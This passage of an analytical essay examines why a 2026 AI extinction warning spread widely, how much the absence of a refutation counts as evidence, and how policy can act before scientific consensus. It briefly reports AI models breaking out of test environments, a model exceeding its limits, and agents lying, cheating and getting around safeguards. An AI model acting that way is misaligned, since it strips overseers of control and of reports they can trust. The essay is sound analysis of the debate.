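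By then the argument was not being ignored. Some lawmakers were in effect accepting it by using it as a premise for legislation, the president had rejected it without addressing any of its steps, and researchers were studying it.

### Why people listened this time

New evidence, visible progress in AI and the standing of the speakers could each explain the attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same before, including Hinton in 2023. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon was less famous than any of them, so his standing cannot explain why his post spread so much further.

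Hubinger's support probably helped, because he still worked for the company and was responsible for the problem he described. But his statement was not new evidence that AI is dangerous. Prominent AI figures had given similar odds for years, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so we should expect many of them to report high estimates whether or not the fear is justified.

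Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any shares, which is hard to reconcile with some people's suspicion that the warnings were marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, as Blondlot was about N-rays.

New evidence seems to explain what politicians did better. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help them slow down. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the incidents on 10 August. He and Sanders announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Some members of Congress were concerned before the summer. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a report on Rep. Min's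 official website, describes an April roundtable at which members were already discussing existential fears.

Public anger about data centres also seems to have mattered. Lichtenberg cites polls in which opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, mainly over electricity bills and local disruption. By September, 64% of Americans in one survey opposed building them rapidly. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

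Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, the models improved, the break-outs happened, the public turned against data centres and a senior insider spoke up. With so many changes and only one large burst of attention, nobody can say how much each change contributed. But there was no new decisive test of the extinction claim in that period, so a claim can get wide attention without one.

### What silence is worth

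The lack of a refutation is strong evidence for the AI risk argument only if people usually refute false claims of that kind. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a true claim goes unrefuted 99% of the time. If scientists would refute a false one nine times in ten, the lack of a refutation has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.10, or 9.9, and raises the probability from 10% to about 52%. If they would refute a false one only one time in twenty, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and the probability rises to 10.4%.

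The opposite inference is equally weak. People who say that the argument would have won over most scientists by now if it were true are assuming that scientists could have confirmed it. The figures below are invented, but they agree with the ones above and add the chance that scientists accept the claim:

| Outcome | True claim, cheap decisive test | False claim, cheap decisive test | True claim, no such test | False claim, no such test |
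|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Refuted | 1% | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Neither | 9% | 9% | 94% | 94% |

If a claim starts with a 10% probability, learning that scientists have not accepted it lowers that probability to about 1% when a cheap decisive test exists, but only to 9.6% when no such test exists.

The AI risk argument has been neither generally accepted nor refuted, and using only one of these facts leaves out half the evidence. In the table, that outcome is equally common for true and false claims because the figures are symmetrical, so the probability stays at exactly 10%. If scientists had a cheap test but accepted true startling claims only half the time, the probability that an undecided claim is true would rise to about 38%. Without a test, such adjustments matter much less, since nearly every claim ends up undecided.

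The chance that someone would have refuted the AI risk argument has also changed over time. Before 2023, critics could expect little credit for refuting an idea that few of their colleagues believed, so their silence was almost no evidence for it. Now AI companies and their investors would gain a great deal from a convincing refutation. Their failure to produce one is slightly stronger evidence, but still weak, because there is no decisive test for them to run.

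Counting papers on each side is not much better, because scholars who find an argument silly rarely spend a year answering it, while those who fear extinction may work on it for their whole careers. Swoboda and colleagues could therefore have found the same imbalance even if most academics thought the argument was wrong.

On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* calls the disagreement a sign of an immature field and advises readers to compare the arguments for themselves. The advice is sensible, but calling the field immature is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of the outcome, because experts in an immature field have less reason to be certain of anything.

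Even one expert's numbers can be hard to interpret. According to news reports, Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% and called 10% within a decade "not unreasonable", while Yudkowsky and Soares's site says Hinton's personal estimate is more than 50%. He may have been answering slightly different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against.

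Two experts can both put a risk at 10% but have different evidence. If one has evidence worth 10% for the risk and 90% against it, that expert's range is just 10%. If the other has evidence worth 10% for it and 20% against it, and no evidence either way for the remaining 70%, the range runs from 10% to 80%. People judging a claim without a decisive test are usually in the second position, and reporting only the 10% leaves out how wide their range is.

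### Slow science and fast machines

If a lack of rebuttals doesn't show whether the arguments are right, governments have to decide whether to act before scientists agree. In 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published an essay on this problem with the subtitle "Will we agree about AI risks in time?" Its author is almost certainly Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the experts Sanders invited to brief senators.

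The essay begins by defending slow science. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and scientists likewise disregard many arguments that a perfectly rational person would give some weight. This slows science, but it lets people with very different starting beliefs agree on "where the giant likelihood ratios lie". Cotra is more worried about extinction than most people, yet she fears that looser standards would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI rules.

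She also thinks these standards have a serious chance of getting us killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, it couldn't get a clear answer, because some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

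Her example of slow science is Arrhenius, whose estimate of global warming came about eighty years before a consensus. Part of that delay came from Ångström's mistaken refutation, which few people cared enough to check, so the example supports her case less than it seems to. More people care about AI, so its critics and defenders may find each other's mistakes sooner.

Cotra is fairly hopeful for a similar reason. Researchers used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and those questions are now settled. There are also thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She thinks scientists could agree on enough of the facts to justify serious technical standards, even if the evidence never becomes as strong as it is for tobacco and lung cancer.

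Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a 2024 essay, which Cotra's partly answers, that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide governments, because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. In their view, a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can check, and an expert's estimate of 10% is not a reason people can check. They favoured policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

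Their objection is strong against a permanent ban with prison sentences. It is less convincing as a general reason to wait for better evidence, because waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives before the danger, which is also an untested forecast. Price's low bar has the opposite fault, since it can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is bad enough.

Both sides could support rules that produce evidence. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of its models' break-ins. It also said the company had not answered when asked how many times in the past year a model used internally had exceeded its limits. Anthropic is far better placed than any outsider to find that number, just as Deryagin was to find out what was in his tubes.
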